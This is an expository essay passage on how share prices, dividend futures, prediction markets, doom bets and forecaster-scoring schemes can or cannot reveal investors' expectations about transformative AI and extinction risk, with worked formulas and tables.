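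### From dividends to shares

A share pays dividends on many dates, so its price is a sum:

share price = sum over all future years of (futures price of that year's dividend × price today of a dollar paid in that year).

Doom leaves the futures prices alone if it is equally likely in every scenario, but it lowers the price of a future dollar, and lowers it more the further away the year is. If dividends grow at a steady rate g, investors discount them at a rate r, and the hazard rate is h, the sum comes to

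share price = dividend / (r + h − g).

With a discount rate of 5%, dividend growth of 3% and no risk of catastrophe, the price is 50 times the dividend. A hazard rate of 1% a year cuts it to 33 times. At that hazard rate, the chance that anyone collects the dividend is 90% in year 10, 61% in year 50 and 37% in year 100. Dividends from distant years make up much of the price at this growth rate.

If investors cut their growth forecast from 3% to 2%, the price would fall by the same amount as if they had added a 1% annual hazard rate. If they instead raised the forecast to 4% and added a 1% hazard rate, the price would stay at 50. At a discount rate of 5%, we can infer from a price of 50 only that expected growth minus the hazard rate is 3%. Someone who thinks the hazard rate is 3% a year must conclude that investors either expect 6% growth or assume a lower hazard rate.

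One reader of a 2023 post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed getting around this by comparing AI shares with other shares. But the hazard rate doesn't cancel between two shares as it does between two payments on the same date, because more of a fast-growing company's value comes from dividends in the distant future. At a 5% discount rate, an AI company whose dividends grow by 4% a year is worth 100 times its dividend, and another company whose dividends grow by 2% is worth 33 times. A 1% hazard rate cuts these multiples to 50 and 25. The AI company's multiple falls from three times the other's to twice, although expected growth is unchanged for both companies.

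The same arithmetic helps with a puzzle in the prices for 6 February. The March S&P 500 future stood at 6,952.75, and the dividend futures for 2026 to 2035 added up to 823.5, which is about 12% of that, or just under 10% when discounted at 4% a year. More than nine tenths of the index's value therefore came from dividends after 2035. If interest rates stayed at 4%, those dividends would have to grow by about 3% a year forever to justify the price, after nine years of almost no growth.

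CME Group's *The Growing Divide Between Equity Indices and Dividend Futures* reports that the S&P 500 rose by 275% between 2016 and June 2026, while the dividends priced in for the following decade rose by 76%. It attributes the gap mostly to technology companies, which pay low dividends and make up a growing part of the index, and suggests that either shares are too expensive because of AI optimism or dividend futures are too cheap. Growing fear of doom can't be the cause, because it would have lowered the index and left the futures unchanged. Investors may well have been paying for AI profits that they expected companies to distribute much later, but several other things also affect these share prices.

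### Why a boom need not raise share prices

In an appendix to their post on why they relied on interest rates, Chow and colleagues called the attempt to get AI expectations out of share prices "simply futile". One of their reasons is that doom would make shares worthless along with everything else. Another is that faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

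The Ramsey rule from the section on interest rates shows how these effects combine. If the dividends of the whole market grow as fast as consumption, and nothing is uncertain except the date of doom, the discount rate is δ + γ · g and the price becomes

share price = dividend / (δ + h + (γ − 1) · g).

With logarithmic utility, γ is 1 and the price relative to the dividend depends only on impatience and the hazard rate, not on growth. With a γ of 2 and impatience of 1% a year, raising growth from 2% to 4% lowers the price from 33 times the dividend to 20. Faster growth raises the price relative to the dividend only if γ is below 1. Chow and colleagues report that Cochrane thinks growth lowers share prices in the realistic case, though their post states the wrong condition for that result, apparently by mistake.

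This applies to the market as a whole, but a company whose profits outgrow the economy can gain from a boom that lowers other share prices. One reader, whose earlier post Chow and colleagues had criticised, defended the use of semiconductor shares on these grounds. He expected chip makers to beat the average investment if investors began to expect transformative growth, and pointed out that Nvidia had risen by about 161% in less than a year. The rise is good evidence that investors expected Nvidia to sell more chips. It's harder to say how much of it came from a chance of transformative AI because, as another reader noted, nobody can observe what Nvidia would be worth if such AI were impossible.

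### Who would own the gains

The companies whose shares investors can buy may not be the ones that profit from AI. When Chow and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' profits, and they thought other developers might make similar promises. They also thought it very plausible that a government would take over a company that had built transformative AI and share out the benefits. Competition could also limit profits by passing the gains to customers as lower prices.

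Even if investors were sure that a privately held OpenAI would build transformative AI within a year, share indexes would not have to rise. One commenter disagreed, because Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in return for up to a reported $105 billion. Companies like Microsoft traded at about ten times yearly revenue, so he estimated that the deal could be worth $1 trillion, or about 60% of Microsoft's value. Another commenter replied that the multiple applies to one year's revenue, while the $105 billion would arrive over many years. If it were spread over ten years, the deal would be worth a tenth as much. Microsoft's shares rose by about 1% when it announced the deal, an ordinary daily movement.

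The disagreement shows how much a conclusion about AI can depend on the terms of one contract. Estimating when investors expect transformative AI also requires forecasting who would own it, which is probably no easier.

### AI shares as insurance against AI

Investors may even buy AI shares because they expect AI to hurt them. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), by Federal Reserve Board economist Andrew Chen, models this possibility with one household that represents the typical investor in public shares. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. Total consumption then rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves because AI takes over work that used to earn its income, so the household consumes 25% less.

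The winners are the owners of private AI capital, such as founders and early investors. The household can't buy their stakes, and some of the companies may not exist yet. It can buy public AI shares, whose dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level in a singularity, compared with 1.2 times for other shares. Chen sets γ at 4, so after losing a quarter of its consumption the household values an extra unit of consumption 3.2 times as much as before. AI shares pay most when the household most values extra consumption, so it will pay a higher price for them.

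| Chance of a singularity each year | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | AI shares: price / dividend | Other shares: price / dividend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% yearly chance of a singularity is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others. If a fifth of singularities are fatal, the ratio falls to 1.7, about what it would be if the yearly chance were 0.8% and none were fatal. The ratio depends almost entirely on the yearly chance of a singularity that people survive, which is 0.8% in both cases. As in the first section, the chance of extinction is subtracted from the chance of a boom, so an observer who left out extinction would underestimate how likely investors thought a singularity was.

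The result depends on the assumption that the household cannot buy private AI stakes. If it could, the extra value of AI shares would mostly disappear. The result also depends on the assumption that the typical investor lives mostly off work that AI can replace. Very rich investors, whose expectations should dominate prices if Chow and colleagues are right, have little need for AI shares as insurance, and many of them also own private stakes. Chen compares the model with the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that faster profit growth explains part of that difference.

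Chen also discloses that AI wrote nearly all of the paper. He supplied an outline of a page and a half, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the model, wrote the proofs and the text, and revised them in response to 25 automatic tests. He picked the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand. He acknowledges in the preface that a proposition about when households would block AI development is wrong as written, because his outline should have excluded extinction from that part, and that the agents missed important literature, including Andrews and Farboodi.

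The paper also treats consumption after extinction as zero, when it should be undefined. This matters in principle because the formula for marginal utility gives an infinite value at zero consumption, while theory requires a value of zero for doom. The pricing calculation avoids the problem by setting the payoff in that state to zero. A hand calculation reproduces the table's figure of 13.3 for other shares without using the faulty proposition. The pricing mechanism seems sound, but a model with one household and one kind of shock can show only that insurance might explain high AI valuations, not how much of them it explains.

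### Growth inferred from investment

Wachter and Wachter avoid some of these obstacles by starting from what AI companies spend. The five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their capital spending. If, as the model assumes, they keep building data centres until one more would earn no profit, we can infer from their spending how much growth they expect.

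In the model, the planned spending implies that a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom of that size in each of two years. Their scenarios add 5 to 58 percentage points to economic growth by 2030, and AI ends up as 8% to 39% of the economy. Expected long-term growth is about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk.

The risk of doom has less effect on investment than on share prices, because data centres must earn back their cost quickly. If a data centre earns its returns evenly over five years, a hazard rate of 1% a year lowers the value of those returns by only about 2.5%, compared with a third for the share in the earlier example. Heavy spending on data centres is very little evidence that the companies think doom unlikely, because a firm that saw a one-in-ten chance of doom within thirty years could still spend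 almost as much.

The spending seems to be evidence about growth given survival, though mainly about what the companies believe. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* calls it a good measure of AI firms' beliefs but notes that the conclusion depends on assumptions about market power and the probability of booms. The 50% is an assumption, chosen to produce scenarios in line with industry forecasts. Firms might also overspend because they fear falling behind a rival. The estimate of long-term growth still depends partly on share prices, because Wachter and Wachter use the value of the whole stock market to set the chance of booms after the two-year window.

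Their results also complicate the argument that low interest rates show investors do not expect transformative AI. With logarithmic utility and no uncertainty, raising growth from 2% to 7% would raise the real interest rate by five percentage points. In their model the safe rate rises by only about half a point, because the growth is so risky that people also save more as a precaution, while the extra return investors require on shares rises by about three points. Christensen and Rudebusch estimate that the US natural rate has risen by about one point since 2020, which is more than the rise in this model. Low rates are therefore compatible with an uncertain forecast of 7% growth, though they are still hard to reconcile with a confident forecast of 30%.

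### Share prices around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi used the method they had applied to bonds to study the S&P 500 and Nvidia, whose revenue should depend on AI progress whichever developer is ahead. Around model releases, both mostly moved as they did around randomly chosen dates, with brief exceptions early in the six weeks before a release. This was true of releases that moved forecasts of general AI earlier and of those that moved them later.

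A response in the index would be hard to see because the changes in bond yields were small. If investors had cut the hazard rate by 0.098 percentage points per release, as one interpretation of the bond data requires, a share worth 50 times its dividend would have risen by about 5%. If they had cut expected growth by 0.049 points and γ were 2, it would have risen by about 2.5%, because the lower discount rate outweighs the lower dividends. The S&P 500 often moves by more than that in twelve weeks for unrelated reasons, and many of the 30 windows overlap. The share data therefore can't be used to tell whether yields fell because investors feared doom less or because they expected less growth.

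The result for Nvidia is more surprising, since an impressive model should raise expected demand for chips. Investors may have learned about the models' abilities before the six-week window opened, or may have cared more about the orders Nvidia reports each quarter than about what a new model can do. Either would explain how its shares could rise a long way over three years without moving clearly around the releases.

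## Contracts on human extinction and bets paid in advance

Bond and share prices reflect the chance of doom, but also growth, impatience and guesses about who will own the profits. Prediction markets seem to measure the chance of most events more directly. Traders buy contracts that pay 1 if a particular event happens, and people usually take a price of 0.10 to mean that traders see about a 10% chance of it. That reading would be wrong for human extinction, because nobody could collect on a contract that pays if it happens.

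### Two contracts and a bond

Suppose an exchange offers contracts on whether humanity will be extinct ten years from now. "Yes" pays 1 if it is, and "no" pays 1 if it isn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so the exchange can safely issue one of each to anyone who deposits 1. "Yes" is worth nothing to its holder, however likely extinction is, because nobody would be alive to collect. "No" pays 1 whenever anyone is alive to collect, so it is in effect a ten-year bond, worth 0.61 at an interest rate of 5% a year.

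A trader who creates a pair therefore pays 1 for contracts worth 0.61. The exchange could invest his deposit and pass on the interest, which would make "no" worth 1, but then he would only break even. Nobody gains by creating the contracts, so they would not exist in a market of careful investors.

Fear of extinction would lower the prices of a "no" contract and a ten-year government bond by the same proportion, so their ratio would stay at 1 no matter how likely investors thought extinction was. If the contract traded below the bond, the most likely reason would be that investors trusted the exchange less than the government.

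### Prices on Manifold

People trade such contracts anyway, mainly on Manifold, a website whose users write the questions and bet mostly with play money called mana. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong from about early 2025, compares several Manifold markets on extinction. The table adds the price from Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* and a more recent price from a Manifold market with 814 traders on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100.

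| Question | Date of price | Price of "yes" | Yearly return on "no" if held to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Martin Randall's market) | early 2025 | 5% | 1.1% |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Eliezer Yudkowsky's market) | early 2025 | 13% | none, because the market ends in 2027 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2060 | early 2025 | 12–13% | 0.4% |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2150 | early 2025 | 12–13% | 0.1% |
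| AI kills more than 5% of humans within three months, before 2030 | March 2025 | 5% | 1.1% |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | June 2026 | 14% | 0.2% |

Someone who thinks 14% is far too high can buy "no" for 0.86 and receive 1 in 2100, a return of 0.2% a year. If he can earn 5% a year elsewhere, he should wait until the price of "yes" rises above 97%, or above 21% in Randall's market. Below those levels, he would earn less by correcting a price that is too high than by investing elsewhere. Correcting a price that is too low means buying "yes", which pays only when nobody is left to collect. Scrooge McDuck, a pseudonymous user who writes markets on AI disasters, concludes in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that the extinction prices "trade more like opinion polls".

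The prices fit together badly, as one would expect if nobody earns anything by correcting them. At face value, 13% by 2030 and 12–13% by 2150 would mean that AI poses almost no danger after 2030. In another Manifold market, extinction from any cause before 2030 at one time traded below a comparable market on extinction by AI alone, which is impossible if the prices are probabilities. A trader who wanted to close that gap would buy "yes" in the first market and "no" in the second, but only the "no" could ever pay him. (There is one odd exception. The rules count only biological humans, so if everybody had become a digital copy by 2030, the holders of "yes" might still collect.)

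Some people buy "yes" because they hope to sell it at a higher price. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction by AI is very likely, designed his market for this purpose. Manifold will cancel it in 2027 and return the mana that traders put in, but until then they can profit by selling "yes" for more than they paid. Since no event will ever settle the question, the actual risk affects the price only through what traders think of it.

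The market on the death of more than 5% of humanity could pay out if most people survived, but Yudkowsky pointed out that AI kills everyone in most of the cases he fears. The price covers only cases in which AI kills around half a billion people and Manifold still settles its markets. Only seven people had traded in the market.

Other users have looked for questions that would be settled while people can still collect. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists one on whether Yudkowsky will ever say he is more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. The user Scrooge McDuck created a series on the size of AI disasters before 2029, hoping to infer the chance of the largest ones from the smaller ones, as one can with plagues and wars. This method has the same weakness as Hanson's argument from small losses of capital, because an AI takeover might come without smaller disasters first.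 The series also had few traders, and in early 2025 they gave a higher chance to a disaster killing at least 10,000 people (56%) than to one killing at least 1,000 (55%).

### Markets that end without payment if everyone dies

Manifold will cancel its market *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* if nobody survives, so the market's prices are probabilities given survival. In September 2025, its 28 traders put 33% on an "AI winter", 27% on benign superintelligence, 17% on an international moratorium and 23% on anything else. Someone who accepts the 27% and sees a 40% chance of extinction by 2035 should put the overall chance of benign superintelligence at about 16%.

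Cancelling the market after extinction doesn't change what the contracts are worth, because nobody would be alive to use a refund or a prize. Every contract that pays in 2035 depends on people being alive to collect, whether the question is about AI or the weather. The cancellation rule is useful mainly because it makes readers less likely to mistake the prices for unconditional probabilities.

The options' labels can still mislead traders. The creator counts any superintelligence that leaves some humans alive as benign, even if it has killed many people. The creator also counts it as an AI winter if people are alive and governments have not seriously restrained AI, even if superintelligence still seems to be coming. A trader who expects fast progress but no superintelligence before 2035 should therefore bet on AI winter.

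Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, which Yudkowsky wrote, covers an even smaller set of futures. Traders bet on why AI that matches human abilities turned out well. In March 2026 the leading answer, at 17%, was that some simple method of training the AI to be kind just works. Prices in such a market add up to about 100% whether traders think a good outcome is likely or nearly impossible. Yudkowsky also warns that a long list of ways things could go well makes success look likelier than it is.

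### The sceptic pays first

Two people can bet on extinction if the one who doesn't expect it pays in advance. Caplan (2017), an economist at George Mason University, announced such a bet with Yudkowsky in January of that year. Caplan sent him $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for consumer prices, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date. An AI takeover that left people alive without property would therefore count as a win for Caplan, although he might be unable to collect. He said he would gladly have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases either.

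For nine years nobody else took up the offer. Caplan (2026) then announced a second bet, with Greg Colburn, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Colburn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on the same date.

To see what chance of doom these terms imply, suppose the sceptic pays 1 now and the pessimist repays M after T years if the world exists. Let r be the yearly real return that either would want for waiting if survival were certain. A certain payment of M would then be worth M / (1 + r)^T today. With a chance p of doom, it is worth only 1 − p times as much. The bet is fair when this equals the 1 that changes hands today, so the break-even chance of doom is

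p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / M.

The pessimist expects to gain if he thinks doom is more likely than this, and the sceptic expects to gain if he thinks it is less likely. M is 2 in both bets.

| Real return wanted for waiting | Break-even chance of doom, 2017 bet (13 years) | Break-even chance of doom, 2026 bet (just under 4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 39% |

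At a 2% interest rate, the 2017 bet implies a hazard rate of about 3.3% a year, and the 2026 bet about 15%. Caplan noted that the second bet was a much better deal for him because he would double his money in less than four years. He added that people who fear AI should think the opposite, because AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

### Why a loan is better for the pessimist

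The formula compares the bet with doing nothing. But if Yudkowsky could borrow $100 for thirteen years at 2% above inflation, he would owe $129 in 2030 instead of $200. If the world ended first, he would repay nothing either way. The loan is therefore cheaper for him whatever he thinks the chance of that is.

Caplan faces the same choice from the other side. A safe inflation-linked bond at 2% would give him $129 in 2030, and the bet would give him $200 on the same date. He collects on either one only if the world survives, so if he trusts Yudkowsky to pay, he should prefer the bet whatever the chance of doom. The chance of doom cancels for the same reason it cancels in the ratio of two prices.

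No repayment M makes the bet better than the market for both the pessimist and the sceptic. If M is above (1 + r)^T, the pessimist does better with the loan, and if it is below, the sceptic does better with the bond. Caplan seems to have understood this, since he described it as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

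A bank loan is less convenient than this bet. At 6% a year before inflation, a debt of $100 grows to $213 in thirteen years, or about $165 in 2017 money if prices rise by 2% a year, which is less than the $200 Yudkowsky promised. But a bank would normally want instalments. With equal yearly payments of $11.30, the borrower would have paid back $56.50 if the world ended after five years. A bank might also want a house as security, whereas Yudkowsky only had to promise one payment at the end. A pessimist who had already borrowed all he could from banks could reasonably accept the bet.

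**Credit risk.** Caplan might not get his money even if the world survives. One reader thought the most important question was whether both men would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Another suspected that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was connected to his beliefs, since a person who expects the world to end has less reason to save. If Caplan saw a 20% chance of not being paid in a surviving world, his break-even chance of doom at a 2% interest rate would fall from 35% to 19%. The chances of survival and repayment affect the bet's value only through their product, so an outsider can't separate them. The extra 3.5 points of yearly interest could be an ordinary charge for an unsecured loan to a private person.

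The bet puts the pessimist's reputation at risk. He loses in public if he is wrong and gets no credit if he is right, because nobody survives. If Yudkowsky would pay $100 to avoid the embarrassment, the bet costs him $300 in worlds that survive, and at a 2% discount rate, the chance of extinction at which he breaks even rises from 35% to 57%. On the other hand, the bet immediately draws attention to his cause, which might be worth more than $100 to him. His reputation also makes him more likely to pay, which is partly why Caplan could lend without security.

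Yudkowsky warned readers not to infer much from the bet. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky said he asked to bet on the end of the world to take advantage of Caplan's winning record, not necessarily because he held a strong view about the risk. The terms required Caplan to say so in his announcement.

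A reader reported an earlier bet, in which he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. The reader will get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds superintelligent AI outside human control and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to gain if he thinks the chance of this is below 1%. But he could think that either because he is nearly certain that such an AI would kill everyone or because he doubts that anyone will build one.

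Caplan counts it against people who fear AI that he has never met one who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years. He thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This seems too strong. In the earlier example, Alice saw a 50% chance that the world would end in five years, yet the best rearrangement of her spending was worth only as much to her as spending 3% more each year. She also had a 50% chance of having to live with her debts. Not borrowing is some evidence that a person who claims to be certain of catastrophe doesn't believe it, but much weaker evidence that someone who claims to see a 20% risk is insincere.

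### Paying forecasters before the event

A forecaster whose reward depends on the outcome has the same problem as the holder of "yes". In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) gives the example of a manager who asks a forecaster for the chance that his firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If he pays her after the quarter ends, she only gets the money if the firm survives, so she does best to report a chance of zero. The usual Brier score penalises a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she forecasts extinction with probability p, her penalty is p² in every world where humanity survives, so forecasting zero minimises it whatever she believes.

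For many questions that are hard to check, a small chance of learning the truth is enough to keep people honest. This doesn't work for extinction, because people could only learn that it had not happened. A Manifold market tries to get around this by polling experts in 2100 on the probability that people in 2023 should have given to an AI catastrophe before 2075. But the experts will know that humanity survived, so they may underestimate how great the danger was.

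Another approach is to pay forecasters before the outcome is known, according to how well they predict each other. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for being close to the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to work carefully can best predict its answer by carefully estimating the truth herself.

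Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They would win if they all did serious research and answered 500 million, but also if they all answered zero. If the others know that at least one of them always does the research, they can no longer expect to win by answering zero. A forecaster also gains nothing by using information that the other group won't have. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

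To test the method, they recruited 1,284 people online in June 2021 and asked them to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group competed for prizes based on the true outcomes, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, people who had done very well in earlier tournaments. A control group's prizes did not depend on accuracy. Errors are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better.

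| Basis of the prize | Median error, single best guess | Median error, whole range of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Predicting the panel worked as well as predicting the outcome on the first measure and slightly worse on the second (p = 0.03). Lehmann objects that this was not quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because the participants tried to match people they knew to be better forecasters, who were themselves competing to predict the true outcomes. The participants could reasonably treat the panel's answer as a substitute for the truth. This advantage would shrink for forecasts of extinction, because no panel has a record of getting those right.

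Lehmann also reports a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues that is more relevant here because it concerned low-probability events. People scored against a combination of other people's forecasts were more accurate than people who were simply asked for a forecast, and about as accurate as people scored against the outcome.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply the idea to a market. Traders make predictions one after another, and after each prediction the market may close at random. Nearly all of them are then paid according to the last prediction. If a trader predicts p and the last trader predicts q, her score is

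q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p),

which is highest on average when p equals the q she expects. The last trader has seen the earlier predictions and has some information of her own, so an earlier trader who expects her to reason well should report an honest estimate. The market can close within days, and nobody has to survive a catastrophe to collect.

The evidence for such schemes is thin, and some of it is discouraging. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of them and does not yet recommend using any in science, policy or business, mainly because most are too complicated for participants to understand. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, people who earned money for matching each other's reports soon learned to coordinate on false ones, while people paid a flat fee were more truthful. Telling people that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining the scheme, works fairly reliably.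 In one experiment, people asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically donate said 77%, those who actually had to donate gave 44%, and those told that honest answers would score best said 47%. But the claim that honesty earns the most may be false, and people may stop believing it if researchers use it too often.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless recommend reciprocal scoring for forecasts of extinction and similar catastrophes. They argue that even modest improvements in forecasts covering only the next one to five years could save a great many lives. The method would be hardest to use where experts disagree most. A forecaster who thinks the panel underestimates the risk by a factor of ten scores best by giving the panel's number. On Metaculus in early 2025, the middle half of forecasts of the chance that an AI catastrophe,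 if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of humanity ranged from 15% to 87.5%. With opinions that far apart, the choice of panel would largely determine the forecasts.

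## What prices say about when transformative AI arrives

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but a bet that AI will reach some milestone by a given date can pay out if people survive the milestone. Exchanges now sell such bets for real money, mostly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. If traders think AGI might kill them, the price of a bet on its arrival can make it look further off than they believe.

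### Bets on an announcement

Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events, lets people bet on when OpenAI will achieve AGI. In early April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page for users of its cryptocurrency wallet, listed the chances as 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Taken at face value, these prices imply about a 13% chance of success in each year from 2027 to 2029, if OpenAI hasn't succeeded before that year. At that rate, the total chance passes 50% late in 2030.

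Kalshi's rules count OpenAI as having achieved AGI when OpenAI announces that it has. A similar contract on Polymarket, a rival exchange, pays if the company "or an official representative" announces this by the end of 2026, and credible news reports count as evidence.

The wording of these contracts could soon matter. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived and credited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang's post drew both support and criticism. Huang doesn't speak for OpenAI, so his post could not settle either contract. But TechSpot lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among those who think AGI is already here. If Brockman said so in public, holders of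 "yes" on Polymarket could argue that an official representative had announced it, and holders of "no" could reply that he was only giving an opinion. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, so the company does not seem about to announce AGI. Traders therefore have to predict both what OpenAI's models can do and what the company will find it convenient to say.

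Few people trade these contracts. Struct, a site that tracks trades on Polymarket, counted 504 traders and $78,000 of trading in the 2026 contract by June. The 2025 contract had 1,000 traders and $358,000 of trading, and "yes" sold for a tenth of a cent near the end. By contrast, by 28 October 2026 traders had put $6 million into a Polymarket contract on when Anthropic, another AI developer, would list its shares, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026).

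Insider trading is another difficulty. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets*, writes that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. An OpenAI employee who knew of a planned announcement could make the price more accurate by trading on it, but outsiders who suspected this would have less reason to trade.

### The odds given survival

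A better contract for studying transformative AI would pay on a fixed date if the technology had arrived by then, regardless of what any company said. Suppose that on that date "yes" pays 1 if the technology has arrived and "no" pays 1 if it hasn't. Let p be the chance traders give to its arrival by then, and d the chance of doom before the payment date if it does arrive. Assume for now that doom happens only if the technology arrives.

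"Yes" pays in a share p × (1 − d) of all possible futures, because a share p × d ends in doom. "No" pays in a share 1 − p. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of transformative AI given survival:

odds given survival = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p) = unconditional odds × (1 − d).

In the first section's example, investors saw a 40% chance of transformative AI and a 75% chance that it would end in doom. The unconditional odds of transformative AI are therefore 2 to 3. Multiplying them by 0.25, the chance of avoiding doom, gives 1 to 6, a probability of 14.3%. The lower value of money in the boom then cuts the odds to 1 to 60, a risk-neutral probability of 1.6%. Despite their 40% estimate, these investors would thus trade "yes" at less than a fiftieth of the price of a bond paying on the same date.

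The same effect makes prices imply a later arrival date. Suppose investors think that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, with even odds that it arrives within ten years, and that any doom follows at once. Suppose also that an exchange offers "yes" and "no" contracts on whether it arrives by each possible deadline. With no risk of doom and no change in wealth, the two contracts would cost the same for a deadline ten years away. With a 50% chance that arrival is fatal, that deadline would be 16 years away, with 75% it would be 23, and with 90% it would be 35. If the survivors were also ten times as rich, the deadline in the 75% case would be 54 years away. Taken at face value, that price would put arrival around 2080, although the investors expected it around 2036.

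Catastrophes not caused by AI add a term to the formula. If c is the chance that nobody can collect if transformative AI never arrives, the odds are multiplied by (1 − d) / (1 − c). Such catastrophes include a war that stops the exchange from paying and extinction from a pandemic. With a c of 15%, the 14.3% in the example becomes 16.4%. The distortion depends only on how the chance of collecting differs between futures with and without transformative AI. If investors thought AI would protect humanity from other dangers, d would be smaller than c and the price would exaggerate the chance of transformative AI.

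### Working back from a price

We can also run the formula in reverse. If q is the probability given survival, the unconditional probability is

p = q / (q + (1 − q) × (1 − d)).

The table starts from prices already corrected for other distortions, such as interest and the lower value of money in a boom.

| Corrected price of "yes" | Chance of transformative AI if d is 0.1 | If d is 0.5 | If d is 0.9 |
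|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 53% |
| 25% | 27% | 40% | 77% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% |

A price of 10% could therefore come from investors who doubt that the technology is near or from investors who think it more likely than not and expect it to kill them. An investor who sees a 53% chance of arrival and a 90% chance that it is fatal would pay the same for "yes" as one who sees a 10% chance of arrival and no danger, so the two would have no reason to bet against each other.

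The estimate of d has to come from outside the market, and it must be the investors' own. If investors see no danger, a price of 10% means they put the probability at 10%. A reader convinced that AI would be fatal might put 0.9 into the formula and wrongly conclude that investors put it at 53%. If investors agree with the median machine-learning researcher in the survey that Chow and colleagues cite, whose estimate of d was 10%, the correction is about one percentage point at a price of 10%. The correction is large only if investors are far more frightened than the median researcher, and there is little sign that they are.

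The 1.6% price in the example shows how much depends on the assumptions:

- With a tenfold boom and a 75% chance that it is fatal, it reflects a 40% chance of transformative AI.
- If the chance that it is fatal is only 10%, the same price reflects a 16% chance.
- With a tenfold boom and no danger, it reflects a 14% chance.
- If AI would not make anyone richer either, the chance is simply 1.6%.

Most of the difference between 1.6% and 14% comes from the size of the boom rather than the risk of catastrophe. The simplest explanation of a low price, that investors don't expect much from AI, requires no correction. The formula shows that investors could have high expectations of transformative AI despite a low price, but it provides no evidence that they do.

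Correcting a low price also magnifies any error in it. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows how large such errors can be in an ordinary market. In early November 2026 it displayed a 1.5% chance that Anthropic would list at less than $1.25 trillion. But a "yes" share, paying $1 if that happened, cost 2.4 cents, while a "no" share cost 99.4 cents, which implies a chance of only 0.6%. That gap is harmless for most purposes, but in a contract on transformative AI with d at 0.9, the corrected chance could be anywhere from 6% to 20%.

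### Doom after the payout

Doom affects the price only if it comes before the payment date. If investors expected AI to arrive and kill people ten years later, they could still collect when it arrived and spend the money. For a contract that pays soon after the technology arrives, d is therefore much smaller than the overall chance that the technology proves fatal.

Suppose that once transformative AI exists, the hazard rate of doom is 10% a year. Suppose also that investors see a 40% chance that transformative AI exists by the payment date, and that money is worth the same to them in every state where they survive.

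| Time between arrival and payment | Chance of doom in between | Price of "yes" relative to a bond |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1% | 40% |
| One year | 10% | 38% |
| Ten years | 63% | 20% |
| Twenty years | 86% | 8% |

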